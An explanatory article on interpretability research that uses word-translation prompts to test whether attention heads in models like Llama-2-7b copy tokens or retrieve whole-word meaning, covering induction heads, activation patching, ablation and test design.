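# Word translation as a test of whether attention heads retrieve meaning

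## How a language model can carry a word from one place to another

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. Much of what it writes comes from its prompt, the text a user supplies. It may repeat a name from two paragraphs earlier, copy a line of code, or give the English for a French word. In each case, components called attention heads move information about the earlier word to the place where the model is now writing. It is less clear whether a head moves the pieces that spell the word or the word's meaning, since on most text the output would look the same either way.

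*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model copying text to a person copying a leaflet. If the leaflet shows scrambled letters, the person has to copy character by character. If it reads "the false azure in the windowpane", the person can read each word whole and write it from knowledge of English. The finished copy of that phrase would look the same with either method. A translation shows which method was used, because someone who reads "pommes de terre" and writes "potatoes" has not copied letters.

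### Tokens and the residual stream

Models read tokens, which are entries from a fixed list of text fragments. Byte-pair encoding, the usual way of building the list, keeps frequent words whole and splits rarer ones, often without regard to their meaningful parts. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness" split into "un", "h" and "appiness". Llama-2-7b, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta that appears in many of these experiments, splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". A leading space can also change the split. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) notes that "Ralph" can be one token after a space but two, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph.

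The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-2-7b has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has two parts, an attention part and a feed-forward network, or MLP. Each part computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result to that vector. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added since. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is also called the hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next.

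### What an attention head reads and what it writes

The MLP works on each position by itself, so a language model can use earlier tokens only through attention. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers. It predicts the next token from the present token alone, so the best it can do is learn facts like "Obama" often coming after "Barack". Adding MLPs would not give it access to earlier tokens.

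An attention layer contains many heads side by side. Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$. At position $i$, a head computes

$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O\, r_i .$$

The head computes a "value" $v_j$ at every position up to and including $i$, takes a weighted average of those values, and adds a transformed version of the average to the residual stream at position $i$. It computes the weights $A_{ij}$, which sum to one, by comparing a "query" vector computed at position $i$ with a "key" vector computed at each position $j$. The better the match, the larger the weight. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ are fixed once training ends.

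The weights $A_{ij}$ determine where a head attends, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ separately determine what it writes. Two heads could both put all their weight on the token "ane" in "windowpane", with one writing that the token is "ane" and the other writing something about glass and houses. A plot of the attention weights would be identical for both heads.

Information can also move in several steps. One head can move it to a position in between, and a head in a later layer can pick it up there. But every route from an earlier word to the answer goes through attention heads, so asking whether the model retrieves tokens or meaning means asking what particular heads write.

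### The induction head

The best-known head of this kind, the induction head, simply copies tokens from earlier in the text. Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found and named it in small models with two attention layers and no MLPs. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, the head predicts that B will follow A again. For example, if a text contains "waxwing", which splits into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", the head predicts "ax" after the next "w".

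1. At the first ax, a head in the earlier layer has looked one position back and added a record to the residual stream there: the token before this one was w.
2. At the second w, the induction head forms a query from w. Its keys draw on the records from step 1, so they describe the token *before* each position. The best match is therefore the position of ax, one place after the first w.
3. The head reads ax from that position and writes a vector that raises the score of ax.
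4. The model outputs ax. The same procedure now starts from ax and leads to wing.

If the current token has not appeared earlier in the text, the head attends to the first token and contributes almost nothing. The standard form of this circuit needs at least two attention layers, because step 2 uses the output of a head in an earlier layer.

The rule doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used this to test larger models on a random sequence of tokens repeated twice, where knowledge of language couldn't help. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence ("prefix matching") and raised that token's score ("copying"). Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derive from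 a simplified model that the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length.

The post *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that "induction head" has two definitions, a mechanism in toy models and a behaviour in large ones, and that the behaviour does not establish the mechanism. Passing the random-token test shows only the behaviour. It does not show what a head does on ordinary text, where copying the next token may be only a fallback.

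### Why token copying does not give a translation

Feucht and colleagues use "pommes de terre" to show where token-by-token copying fails. In their example, the French phrase is four tokens long and its translation, "potatoes", is two, "pot" and "atoes". An induction head can only promote tokens that appear in the text it copies from, and neither English token appears in the French.

Equipping the head with a dictionary for single tokens would not rescue it. "Pommes" alone means apples and "terre" means earth, while a fragment such as p means nothing at all. To write pot, the model has to use the phrase as a whole. (The atoes that follows is less of a puzzle, since ordinary knowledge of English may be enough to finish the word, so most of the difficulty sits in the first token.)

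Olsson and colleagues found a head in layer 7 of a 40-layer model that passed their test for induction heads and also tracked translations. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, it attended to the earlier translation of the word that came next, even where the languages order their words differently. Its prefix-matching score was 0.85, but its copying score was only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied literally. It did not always directly raise the correct word's score, and they guessed that later layers had to process its output first. One explanation they offered was that earlier layers had already placed the French and English words close together in the vector space, so the head was "copying" something both languages shared.

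That suggestion concerned one head, and no experiment had tested it. Feucht and colleagues later searched systematically for such heads and called them concept induction heads, to distinguish them from the token induction heads described above.

### How a split word comes together at its last token

A head can fetch the meaning of "windowpane" only if the model has already stored that meaning at some position. The natural place is the word's last token, because heads cannot read later tokens. The position of "window" cannot contain anything about "p" or "ane", so the whole word is first available at "ane". Researchers call assembling a word from its tokens detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to work from 2022, which found neurons that responded to "Libertarian" even though the tokenizer had split it into "Libert" and "arian".

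Much of the evidence comes from activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt and saves one internal activation. They then run the model on a base prompt, replace the corresponding activation with the saved one, and let the run continue. If the output or a later state shifts towards what the source prompt produced, the saved activation carried information that caused the shift.

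Busigin and Pinter (2026) give a very small example in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They forced Llama-2-7b to read "poor" as "po" and "or", and "error" as "err" and "or". The second token is the same in both, so any difference at that position must have come from the first. In the "error" run (the base), they replaced the attention output at "or" in layer 1, counting from zero, with the output from the "poor" run (the source). Near the end of the network, the state at "or" then resembled the one the model computes for an unsplit "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, the swap closed 53% of the gap between the base run and the source run. However, the pairs were chosen so that the model assembles the source word well and the base word badly, which may make the base word easier to override. As a check, they tried ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", which have no split word to assemble.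 There the swap closed 6.2% of the gap, against 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

At this stage, attention delivers information about the earlier fragment rather than the whole word, and the MLP combines it with the fragment already there. In pairs that share their first token instead, such as "folder" and "food", which both start with "fo", patching the attention output closed 1% of the gap and patching the MLP output closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter found this division of labour in all twelve models they tried.

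Their method needs an intact single-token version of each word for comparison, so it can't test a word like "windowpane", which the tokenizer always splits. Kaplan and colleagues provide better evidence for those words. They patched the hidden state of a word's last token into the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", in place of the X. When the state came from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7b wrote out the full multi-token word from that single vector in 64% of cases. It failed to reproduce about 23% of the words from any layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may have no stored entry for these words, but the repetition prompt may also have failed to draw them out.

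Another experiment compared real words with nonwords made by shuffling tokens between words. A simple classifier distinguished the two with up to 89% accuracy from the model's state at the last token, but with only 61% from its state at the token before. That fits the idea that something particular happens in the model when a word is complete.

The two groups disagree about the MLP's role. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving the word from an inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter gradually scaled the layer-1 MLP output from zero to full strength and saw the match with the intact word rise smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, without the jump they would expect from a discrete lookup. In both accounts, the result ends up at the last token. On their study's project page, Feucht and colleagues also report their earlier finding that, in the early layers, these last positions lose information about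 the preceding tokens, as if the word had replaced its spelling. A head that attends to "ane" at the right layer could therefore retrieve "windowpane" from that position alone.

### Taking a head away

Patching shows what an activation can do when researchers insert it. To learn whether a model depends on a head, they ablate, or disable, it. The crudest method is to set the head's output to zero. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports doing this to every induction head in three models predicting synthetic token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters dropped to chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, did little, which suggests that the drop wasn't just general damage from removing so many heads.

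However, zero can be an unnatural value. Later layers were trained with the head's usual output present, so removing it completely may disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the word. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with the head's average output over unrelated text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an induction head adds 5 to the score of ax in the waxwing example, and that its average output would add 0.2. Mean ablation reduces the head's contribution from 5 to 0.2. The head still contributes its typical background signal but nothing it picked up from this prompt, so if the model now fails to write ax, it needed that information. Feucht and colleagues average over 1,024 random documents from the Pile, a large text collection, and substitute the averages at every token position.

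An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret. Olsson and colleagues warn that removing an important head may have little effect if another head does similar work and makes up for the loss. A drop in performance is also ambiguous in translation, because the answer depends on the instruction as well as the word. Removing function vector heads, whose output indicates which task the examples in the prompt demonstrate (such as "answer in English"), damages translation too.

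## Designing a translation test that copying cannot pass

A model can translate the French word "table" into English by copying it, so researchers have to choose words that are spelled differently in the two languages. They also need companion tasks that copying *can* solve, to distinguish a model that can no longer retrieve word meanings from one with a general fault. Two prompt formats recur in these experiments, and they make different demands on the model.

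### The vocabulary list

Feucht and colleagues designed the longer format. The prompt lists ten words in one language, starts a second list with their English translations, and stops at the tenth number. One of their French prompts runs as follows:

```
French vocab:
1. completement
2. inconstitutionnalité
3. flocon
4. chiens
5. vaccinés
6. racontée
7. spécialités
8. parfumée
9. condensateur
10. saumons
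English translation:
1. completely
2. unconstitutionality
3. flake
4. dogs
5. inoculated
6. told
7. specialties
8. fragrant
9. capacitor
10.
```

The model should continue with "salmon". The word pairs come from bilingual dictionaries that Conneau and colleagues published in 2017, and each task has 1,024 prompts.

The model has to find the tenth French word before translating it. The number helps because "10." has already occurred once, directly before "saumons". An ordinary induction head can use that match, but it would promote the first token of "saumons" rather than of its English translation. A model that relied on copying would therefore find the right word but write it in French, which is an easy error to recognise.

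The search can also make the model fail for reasons unrelated to meaning. If it selects the fourth word by mistake, it writes "dogs", which correctly translates "chiens" but scores zero.

### The five-example prompt

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used a shorter format. Their prompt shows four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, "fleur", with the translation left open. The right continuation is 花, "flower". Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, kept the template but gave five solved examples. An English-French prompt of this kind looks like this (they print only the computer, ant and cloud lines, and the other three are illustrative):

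```
English: "computer" - Français: "ordinateur"
English: "book" - Français: "livre"
English: "snow" - Français: "neige"
English: "dog" - Français: "chien"
English: "ant" - Français: "fourmi"
English: "cloud" - Français: "
```

The model should continue with "nu", the first token of "nuage".

Only punctuation and the label "Français" now separate the word to translate from the answer, so the model does not have to search a list of ten. Each line also names both languages, whereas the vocabulary list names them only once, in its headings.

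A model that relied on copying would fail differently here, by answering in the right language but with the wrong word. The label "Français" and its opening quotation mark have already appeared five times, each time followed by a French answer. An induction head that matches on them would promote the start of one of those earlier answers, such as "ordinateur" or "fourmi".

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) also leaves out the language names. One of its French-English prompts gives five pairs, including "bétail" with "livestock" and "boite de conserve" with "can", and ends with "chose" for the model to translate. Only the examples indicate that "chose" is the French word for "thing" here and not the past tense of "choose".

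An experiment can use many prompts but few different words. Dumas and colleagues draw on a list of 200 easily pictured English words, but one of their experiments with 200 pairs of prompts used only 41 different words on one side of the pairs and 38 on the other. Its error bars describe variation between prompts better than variation between words. Şahin and colleagues use 981 concepts from the Open Multilingual Wordnet, a database that links words in many languages to shared concepts.

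### Tasks that copying can solve

A model that fails the vocabulary list may have lost either word meanings or the ability to follow a numbered list. Feucht and colleagues put other tasks into the same layout to distinguish between these possibilities.

| Task | Example | What can solve it | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | saumons → salmon | Meaning | Also needs a change of language |
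| Synonyms | begin → start | Meaning | Many possible answers |
| Antonyms | messy → neat | Meaning | Some answers contain the original word |
| Capitalisation | recover → RECOVER | Either | Copying must include a change of case |
| English copying | recover → recover | Either | Meaning alone could also yield a synonym |
| Nonsense-token copying | ercase → ercase | Verbatim copying | Some random tokens are real words |

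Nonsense copying and translation are the informative pair to compare because each rules out one way of answering. If the researchers have chosen the words well, the model cannot start the English translation by copying a French token, and nonsense such as "ercase" has no meaning to retrieve. The two tasks otherwise share the same layout, and both require the model to find item ten. If disabling some heads ruins translation but leaves nonsense copying intact, the model cannot simply be failing to follow the numbering.

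That result could also arise because translation may be the harder task and so suffer first from any damage. This explanation fails if disabling a different set of heads ruins nonsense copying while translation survives. Neuropsychologists look for the same two-way pattern in patients with brain injuries and call it a double dissociation. Feucht and colleagues report one in Llama-2-7b.

The model should still be able to copy English words when either route is removed, because the other route can also do the copying. A large drop in copying performance would suggest that the removal damaged something both routes depend on.

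Translation and nonsense copying still aren't perfectly matched, since translation also requires knowing vocabulary and switching languages. Synonym and antonym tasks avoid the switch, but they are noisy. The antonym prompt that Feucht and colleagues print pairs "underwater" with "amphibious" and "traditionalism" with "rationalism", which few people would guess. It also pairs "transitive" with "intransitive", where a model could write a prefix and copy the rest. Llama-2-7b does poorly on synonyms even with all its heads in place, so Feucht and colleagues plot every task relative to its own starting accuracy. On such a plot, a hypothetical fall from 80% to 40% would look the same as one from 10% to 5%, although the second would involve only about 50 of the 1,024 prompts.

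The nonsense items have a weakness too, because some are real words, which a head that retrieves whole words could in principle handle. Feucht and colleagues make the items by shuffling the tokens of a random document from the Pile, which avoids tokens that hardly appeared in the model's training data. The results include "ence Camer" and ".points_", but also "fix" and "there".

Wendler and colleagues add two controls to the five-example format. In one, the model repeats a Chinese word after the same label, so copying is enough. In the other, the model fills in a blank, such as supplying "flower" from a description of something people give as a gift and find in gardens. No earlier word in the prompt holds the answer, so a head has no single word to retrieve. They used these tasks to follow the model's predictions from layer to layer, but the fill-in task could also help test heads. If a model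 fails at translation but still completes the descriptions, it can produce the right words in that language, so it more likely fails to retrieve the word from the prompt or to follow the instruction.

### Word pairs that copying can still solve

If a French word and its translation begin with the same token, a copying head gets that token right without translating, so Feucht and colleagues exclude such pairs. Wendler and colleagues had a related reason to exclude them, because they wanted to tell from one token which language the model was about to write, and a token such as "an" occurs in English, French and German. They translated 139 Chinese words into other languages and discarded any translation that shared a token prefix with the English version. They ended up with 56 French words, 104 German and 115 Russian. Shared spelling probably explains most of the French losses, but it can hardly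 explain the missing Russian words, which are written in another alphabet, so other steps probably removed words too.

An exact comparison of first tokens also misses many cognates, words in two languages that have a common origin and similar spelling. The vocabulary list above pairs "completement" with "completely", which share their first eight letters. If the tokenizer splits them at different points, their first tokens differ and the pair passes the filter. Comparing the spelling of the whole words would catch it. Choosing languages with different alphabets removes most cognates of this kind, but languages with non-alphabetic scripts can still share written words. Japanese and Chinese both write "mountain" as 山, so copying gives the correct translation.

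Two different tokens can also have very similar input vectors. Şahin and colleagues give the example of "National" with and without a leading space, whose vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.84 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles). A head that copies one of these tokens may therefore also raise the score of the other. When filtering repeated text out of a training signal, they handled this problem by treating any two tokens with a similarity above 0.3 as a match.

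They preferred the similarity rule to one based on spelling. Among each token's 50 nearest neighbours, the similarity rule treated 7.24% of pairs as equal. A spelling rule that allowed up to three single-letter changes treated 34.8% as equal, and still missed some pairs that were close in the model's vector space.

The same check could screen a list of translation pairs, though a strict cut-off might remove good pairs such as "dog" and "chien", whose vectors could be similar because the words mean the same thing. Removing only pairs with both similar spelling and similar vectors would keep "dog" and "chien" and still remove "National".

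Writing systems with many characters bring a further problem because tokenizers often split characters missing from their vocabulary into bytes. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, a common Chinese character takes three bytes, and the first byte has one of only six values. A test that scored the first token would then give credit for a byte that thousands of characters share. With Japanese as the input language, a head that copied the first byte of the input would often be right by accident. Wendler and colleagues' word selection avoids this because they searched Llama-2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations.

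The correct answer may also already be in the prompt, as the answer to one of the examples. Şahin and colleagues found this in some of their other tasks. One asks which instrument a musician plays and has only four possible answers. If the four were equally common, the right one would appear among five random examples $1 - (3/4)^5 \approx 76\%$ of the time, and a model could do well by repeating answers it had just seen. To prevent this, they draw the examples only from items whose answer differs from the correct one. The problem affects word translation much less because nearly every word has its own answer, and excluding the target changed none of their eight translation scores.

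### Deciding which answers count

Most words have several good translations. A French shop can be a "magasin", a "boutique" or a "commerce", and a test that accepts only one of these will mark correct answers wrong. Dumas and colleagues therefore take all the translations of a concept from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary that groups words by meaning. They collect the tokens with which these words can begin and add up the probabilities that the model gives them:

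$$P(C, \ell) = \sum_{t \in S(C,\ell)} P(\text{next token} = t)$$

Here $C$ is the concept, $\ell$ the output language and $S(C,\ell)$ the set of starting tokens. In an invented example, the model gives a probability of 0.45 to the starting token of "magasin", 0.25 to that of "boutique" and 0.10 to that of "commerce". The score is 0.80, whereas a test that accepted only "magasin" would give 0.45. The set also covers different ways of splitting a word into tokens. For the German "Katze" (cat), it includes both "Katze" and "Kat".

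Larger sets of starting tokens are more likely to overlap. If two of the words being compared could begin with the same token, its probability would count for both. Dumas and colleagues go through random combinations of words, skip any two that express the same concept or share a starting token, and stop when they have enough pairs.

Şahin and colleagues pair one word for each concept in the input language with an English translation. In their printed prompt, "abus" goes with "maltreatment" and "argile" with "mud". If "maltreatment" were the only accepted answer, a model that wrote "abuse" would fail. Adding "abuse" to the answer key would fix this, but a head could then produce most of that answer by copying "abus". A longer list of synonyms therefore has to go through the cognate filter again.

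Another choice is how much of the answer to check. On the vocabulary lists, Feucht and colleagues check only the first token. This is simple, and the start of the word is usually the hard part, but several words can share a first token. For example, "nu" begins "nuage" but is also the French word for "naked".

Checking more of the output can also lead to scoring errors. In a later experiment, Feucht and colleagues let the model write ten tokens and count the result as correct if it contains an accepted answer or forms part of one. That rule allows extra words and different endings, but it would also accept "train" for "rain". Şahin and colleagues require the output to begin with the exact answer, followed by a space, a punctuation mark or the end of the text. This stricter rule rejects "train" for "rain", but it also rejects "clouds" if the listed answer is "cloud".

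Single-token words are much easier to score because the first token is the whole answer, but they are less useful for telling meaning retrieval from copying. If "fleur" is one token, a head that handles one token at a time can access the entire word, and could perhaps map it to "flower" without representing any longer unit. Feucht and colleagues repeated their head-removal experiment with word length held constant, using 256 prompts per task, and found that translation and verbatim copying separated less clearly for single-token words than for longer ones.

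Much of this conflict disappears if the input has several tokens and the answer has one. "Boite de conserve" is a good candidate if the tokenizer keeps "can" whole. "Boite" means box and "conserve" means preserve, so translating the words one at a time would not produce "can". The choice of language also matters, since 55% of the French words in Wendler and colleagues' word lists were single tokens, against 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. Şahin and colleagues always translate into English, which keeps answer lengths comparable across input languages.

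### Meaning, output language and instruction

Even with well-chosen words and fair scoring, a correct answer depends on more than retrieving the word's meaning. To continue the example prompt with "nuage", the model must retrieve the meaning of "cloud", but it must also identify French as the output language and translation as the task, rather than repeating the word or naming something related.

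Losing any one of these can bring accuracy to zero. If the model writes "fourmi", the French for ant, it has kept the output language but lost the meaning. If it writes "Wolke", the German for cloud, only the language is wrong. "Cloud" is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost the output language or taken the task to be repetition. Scoring answers only as right or wrong does not distinguish these errors.

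This is why the drop in translation performance after removing function vector heads is ambiguous. To distinguish the role of these heads from that of concept induction heads, Feucht and colleagues had to look at which wrong answers the model gave in a different experiment.

Dumas and colleagues build this distinction into their scoring. In one of their patching experiments, the source prompt asks for the Italian for "book" and the base prompt asks for the Chinese for "lemon". They move an activation from the source prompt into the base prompt and record the probability of four answers. "Libro" would show that the activation changed both the meaning and the output language. "Limone" would show that it changed only the language, and the Chinese word for "book" would show that it changed only the meaning. If the model still answers with the Chinese word for "lemon", the activation had no visible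 effect on either.

They also wrote prompts that keep the layout of labels and quotation marks but remove the instruction to translate. These prompts pair unrelated words in random languages, such as the German for "cat" with the Italian for "dog". The layout still indicates where an answer belongs, but no rule connects the paired words. In further versions, they replaced the quotation marks with another symbol, shuffled the characters, or left out the examples. Comparing these prompts shows whether an activation carries the instruction to translate or only marks where the next word goes.

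### "Pommes de terre" as a test item

Suppose line ten of the vocabulary list reads "pommes de terre", and the expected answer is "potatoes". The French begins with the token "p" and the English with "pot".

The tokenizer's first token is "p" for the French word and "pot" for "potatoes", so an exact-match filter keeps the pair. But "potatoes" can also be split so that it starts with "p". If the scorer accepts alternative splits, a head that only copies "p" from the French word will get credit. The scorer should either accept only "pot" or check the whole word.

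"Pommes" and "potatoes" are not cognates, and their spellings diverge after the first two letters. A careful researcher would still check the similarity between the vectors for "p" and "pot" and drop the pair if it exceeded the chosen limit. Bytes are not a problem because both answers use plain Latin letters.

The other nine lines must not have "potatoes" as an answer. This excludes "patates", an informal French word for potatoes, which would be a poor test item anyway because it looks so much like the English. "Pommes", with the answer "apples", is also better left out. If it were included and the model wrote "apples" on line ten, nobody could tell whether the model had translated only the first word of the phrase or repeated an earlier answer.

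The long French phrase suits the test, but the two-token answer makes scoring harder. First-token accuracy counts "pot" as correct even if the model goes on to write "pottery", provided the tokenizer splits that word after "pot". The rule that accepts any part of the answer would even accept "pot" alone. Whole-word scoring rejects "pottery" and "pot", but it also rejects "potato" unless the answer key includes the singular. The best option would be whole-word scoring against a short list with "potatoes", "potato" and perhaps "spuds".

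The individual errors can then help identify what went wrong. "Apples" suggests that the model retrieved "pommes" and missed the rest of the phrase. "Kartoffeln", the German for potatoes, would mean that it retrieved the right meaning but answered in the wrong language, and "dogs" that it translated the wrong item in the list. "Pommes" could come from copying or from a failure to switch to English. "Vegetables" would be hard to classify, because the model might have retrieved only a vague version of the meaning, or retrieved the exact meaning and then named the category instead of translating.

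## Finding heads that copy whole words

Llama-2-7b has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each layer, so testing them on translation starts with a shortlist. Feucht and colleagues ranked heads by how much they help a model repeat a name of several tokens in the middle of random text. That task involves no second language and no instruction to translate, so if the top heads also help the model get from "saumons" to "salmon", that result does not simply follow from how they were chosen. If the shortlist had instead been made by removing heads one at a time and keeping those whose loss hurt translation most, the finding that these heads matter for translation would have been nearly circular.

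### The two copying scores

The usual test for an induction head measures its effect on the next token. Feucht and colleagues instead measure its effect on the token after that. Feucht's slides explaining the method, *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* (2026), use the example of "cardinals", split into "card" and "inals". Any head that helps copy this word might raise the probability of "card", but a head that carries the whole word should also raise the probability of "inals", which the model writes one step later.

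The measurement uses activation patching. For "waxwing" (w, ax, wing), with invented filler tokens, the two prompts would look like this:

```
source prompt:  foo bar w ax wing   [new line]   foo bar w
base prompt:    tree 7 of ity run   [new line]   foo bar w
```

The source prompt repeats the same random tokens and the same word, and stops after the word's first token. The base prompt has different random tokens in its first half, so "waxwing" no longer appears there. For each head, the experimenters then do the following:

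1. They run the source prompt and save the head's output at the second "bar".
2. They run the base prompt and substitute the saved output for the head's own output at "bar".
3. They compare the probability of "ax" after the final "w" with its probability in an ordinary run of the base prompt.

The concept copying score is the average change over many words:

$$\text{ConceptCopying}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big[P\big(c_2 \mid \text{base, patched with } a^{(l,h)}\big) - P\big(c_2 \mid \text{base}\big)\Big]$$

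Here $l$ is the layer and $h$ the head within it, $C$ is the set of words or names, $c_2$ is the second token of the name $c$, and $a^{(l,h)}$ is the head's output in the source run at the last random token before the name.

The token copying score comes from the same procedure with random tokens in place of the names, and it looks at the first of them:

$$\text{TokenCopying}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\Big[P\big(r_1 \mid \text{base, patched with } a^{(l,h)}\big) - P\big(r_1 \mid \text{base}\big)\Big]$$

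$R$ is the set of random sequences, and $r_1$ is the first token of each. The model predicts $r_1$ at the patched position and $c_2$ one position later.

Suppose that $C$ contained only three words and that patching one head gave these results (all the probabilities are invented):

| Word | Second token | Base run | Patched run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cardinals | inals | 0.0400 | 0.0409 | +0.0009 |
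| waxwing | ax | 0.0010 | 0.0016 | +0.0006 |
| windowpane | p | 0.0200 | 0.0197 | −0.0003 |

The head's concept copying score is (0.0009 + 0.0006 − 0.0003) / 3 = 0.0004. If patching the same head changed the first token of three random sequences by +0.0001, 0 and −0.0001, its token copying score would be zero. This head would rank high as a concept copier and low as a token copier.

### What a rise in the second token can mean

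The base prompt has no earlier "waxwing" from which a token induction head could copy "ax", as it could in ordinary repeated text. Apart from the final "w", the only information about the word is in what the patched head wrote at "bar". If the head wrote only "the next token is w", that would help little in predicting "ax", since the prompt already contains that "w". So if "ax" becomes more likely, the head's output probably contained information about the rest of the word, which a head in a later layer then moved from "bar" to "w".

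Feucht and colleagues do not rank heads by their effect on the first token of a name. Heads that copy single tokens and heads that copy whole words should both make that token more likely, so the measurement would not distinguish them.

A head could also raise the second token by copying a short list of tokens without treating them as a word. To test this, the experiment also measured how much heads raised the second token of random sequences. Some heads did raise it, but in every model the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect for names. This suggests that it matters whether the tokens form a meaningful unit.

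That baseline doesn't rule out another explanation. In a two-token word, the second token is also the last, so a head could score well by attending to the ends of real words and copying the literal token there. Longer names are better evidence because a head that reads from their last token has to retrieve information about a different token, the second. The names in the experiment vary in length, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

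A head might also make the right token more likely by conveying only a vague hint. Feucht and colleagues used names from CounterFact, a dataset of facts, keeping only the subject of each fact, such as "Paul Chambers" from "Paul Chambers plays bass". A head that conveyed "jazz musician" could make "Chambers" more likely after "Paul" without conveying the name. Random tokens belong to no such category, so the random baseline can't rule this out. Translation is a stricter test because a hint such as "some kind of fish" would not reliably produce "salmon".

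### Results in four models

Feucht and colleagues scored every head of four models on 1,024 CounterFact names. The models were Llama-2-7b, its successor Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b from the Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia-6.9b from the research group EleutherAI. They are similar in size, but Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, Llama-2 on 2 trillion, OLMo-2 on 4 trillion and Llama-3 on more than 15 trillion.

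The top 16 concept copiers cluster in the early-to-middle layers. The top 16 token copiers are more scattered and more often sit in late layers. This fits the idea that heads fetch a word's meaning first and its exact spelling later, but the measurement probably produces part of the difference. A head can affect the second token only if a head in a later layer carries its output to the next position. A head in the last layer writes too late for that, so its concept copying score is zero whatever information it carries, while its token copying score can still be nonzero.

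The two rankings share few of their top heads, though they overlap more in OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b than in the Llama models. Across all heads, the two scores are negatively correlated in Llama-2-7b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b. If both scores just picked out heads with large effects of any kind, they should be positively correlated.

### How much can a score of 0.0011 support?

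Even the highest concept copying score in Llama-2-7b, that of head 14.1 (layer 14, head 1), is only 0.0011. Patching in this head raises the probability of a name's second token by about a tenth of a percentage point on average. The second-highest score is roughly a tenth as large.

A small effect is unsurprising because the experiment inserts the output of only one of 1,024 heads into a prompt that contains nothing to make the other heads produce the name. The signal also has to pass through another head before it can affect the answer. Several heads may need to act together, which Feucht gives as the reason for later using the top heads as a group.

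Still, very different effects could produce the same average. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.0012 would add as much to the score as a rise from 0.3000 to 0.3011, but the first would make the token twelve times as likely, while the second would hardly matter. The whole effect could also come from very few names. Over 1,024 names, an average of 0.0011 adds up to about 1.1, which is what two names would contribute if their second tokens each became 55 percentage points more likely.

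The small scores also weaken the comparison with random tokens. A third of 0.0011 is nearly 0.0004, which is still higher than the second-best concept copier's score. In Llama-2-7b, the threefold margin therefore supports head 14.1 but does not by itself show that any other head on the list beats the baseline. Head 14.1 may not be typical, because it is also the model's strongest function vector head by a large margin. The top concept copier in Llama-3-8b has the same double role.

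The scores seem best used to choose candidate heads. They may put the right heads near the top even if the individual effects are tiny, but further down the list, the order of heads with nearly equal scores could depend on which names happened to be in the sample. Evidence for the heads as a group has to come from other measurements, such as where they attend, what their weights extract, and how translation changes when researchers remove them or move their outputs.

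### Where the heads attend

A head that fetches a whole word should attend to the word's last token, where the model has assembled it. A token copier should attend to the next token it has to write. To check this, Feucht and colleagues used a prompt that stops just before a name is due to be repeated and measured how much attention each head paid to each of these places:

$$\text{LastTokenMatching}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \tilde{A}^{(l,h)}[x'_n, c_m]$$

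$$\text{NextTokenMatching}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \tilde{A}^{(l,h)}[x'_n, r_1]$$

The position $x'_n$ is the final token of the prompt, $c_m$ is the last token of a name with $m$ tokens, and $r_1$ is again the first token of a random sequence. The names have two to five tokens, with each length equally common. Next-token matching is essentially the prefix-matching score that Olsson and colleagues used.

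The tilde on $\tilde{A}$ marks a correction to the raw attention weights. Raw weights can mislead because a head with no relevant information to retrieve often attends to the marker that opens the text, where the value vector may be close to zero. Feucht and colleagues therefore multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position and rescale the results to sum to one. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the opening marker, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.2 on "ane", whose value vector has length 2. The products are 0.08 and 0.40, so the corrected weights are about 0.17 and 0.83.

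In Llama-2-7b, token copying scores correlate with next-token matching at r = 0.63, and concept copying scores correlate with last-token matching at r = 0.44 (p < 0.001 for both). The correlations are also significant in the other three models. With about a thousand heads, though, any correlation above roughly 0.1 reaches p < 0.001, so the sizes are more informative. Next-token matching accounts for about two fifths of the variation in token copying scores (r² = 0.40), and last-token matching accounts for about a fifth of the variation in concept copying scores (r² = 0.19). Feucht and colleagues describe the plots as noisy.

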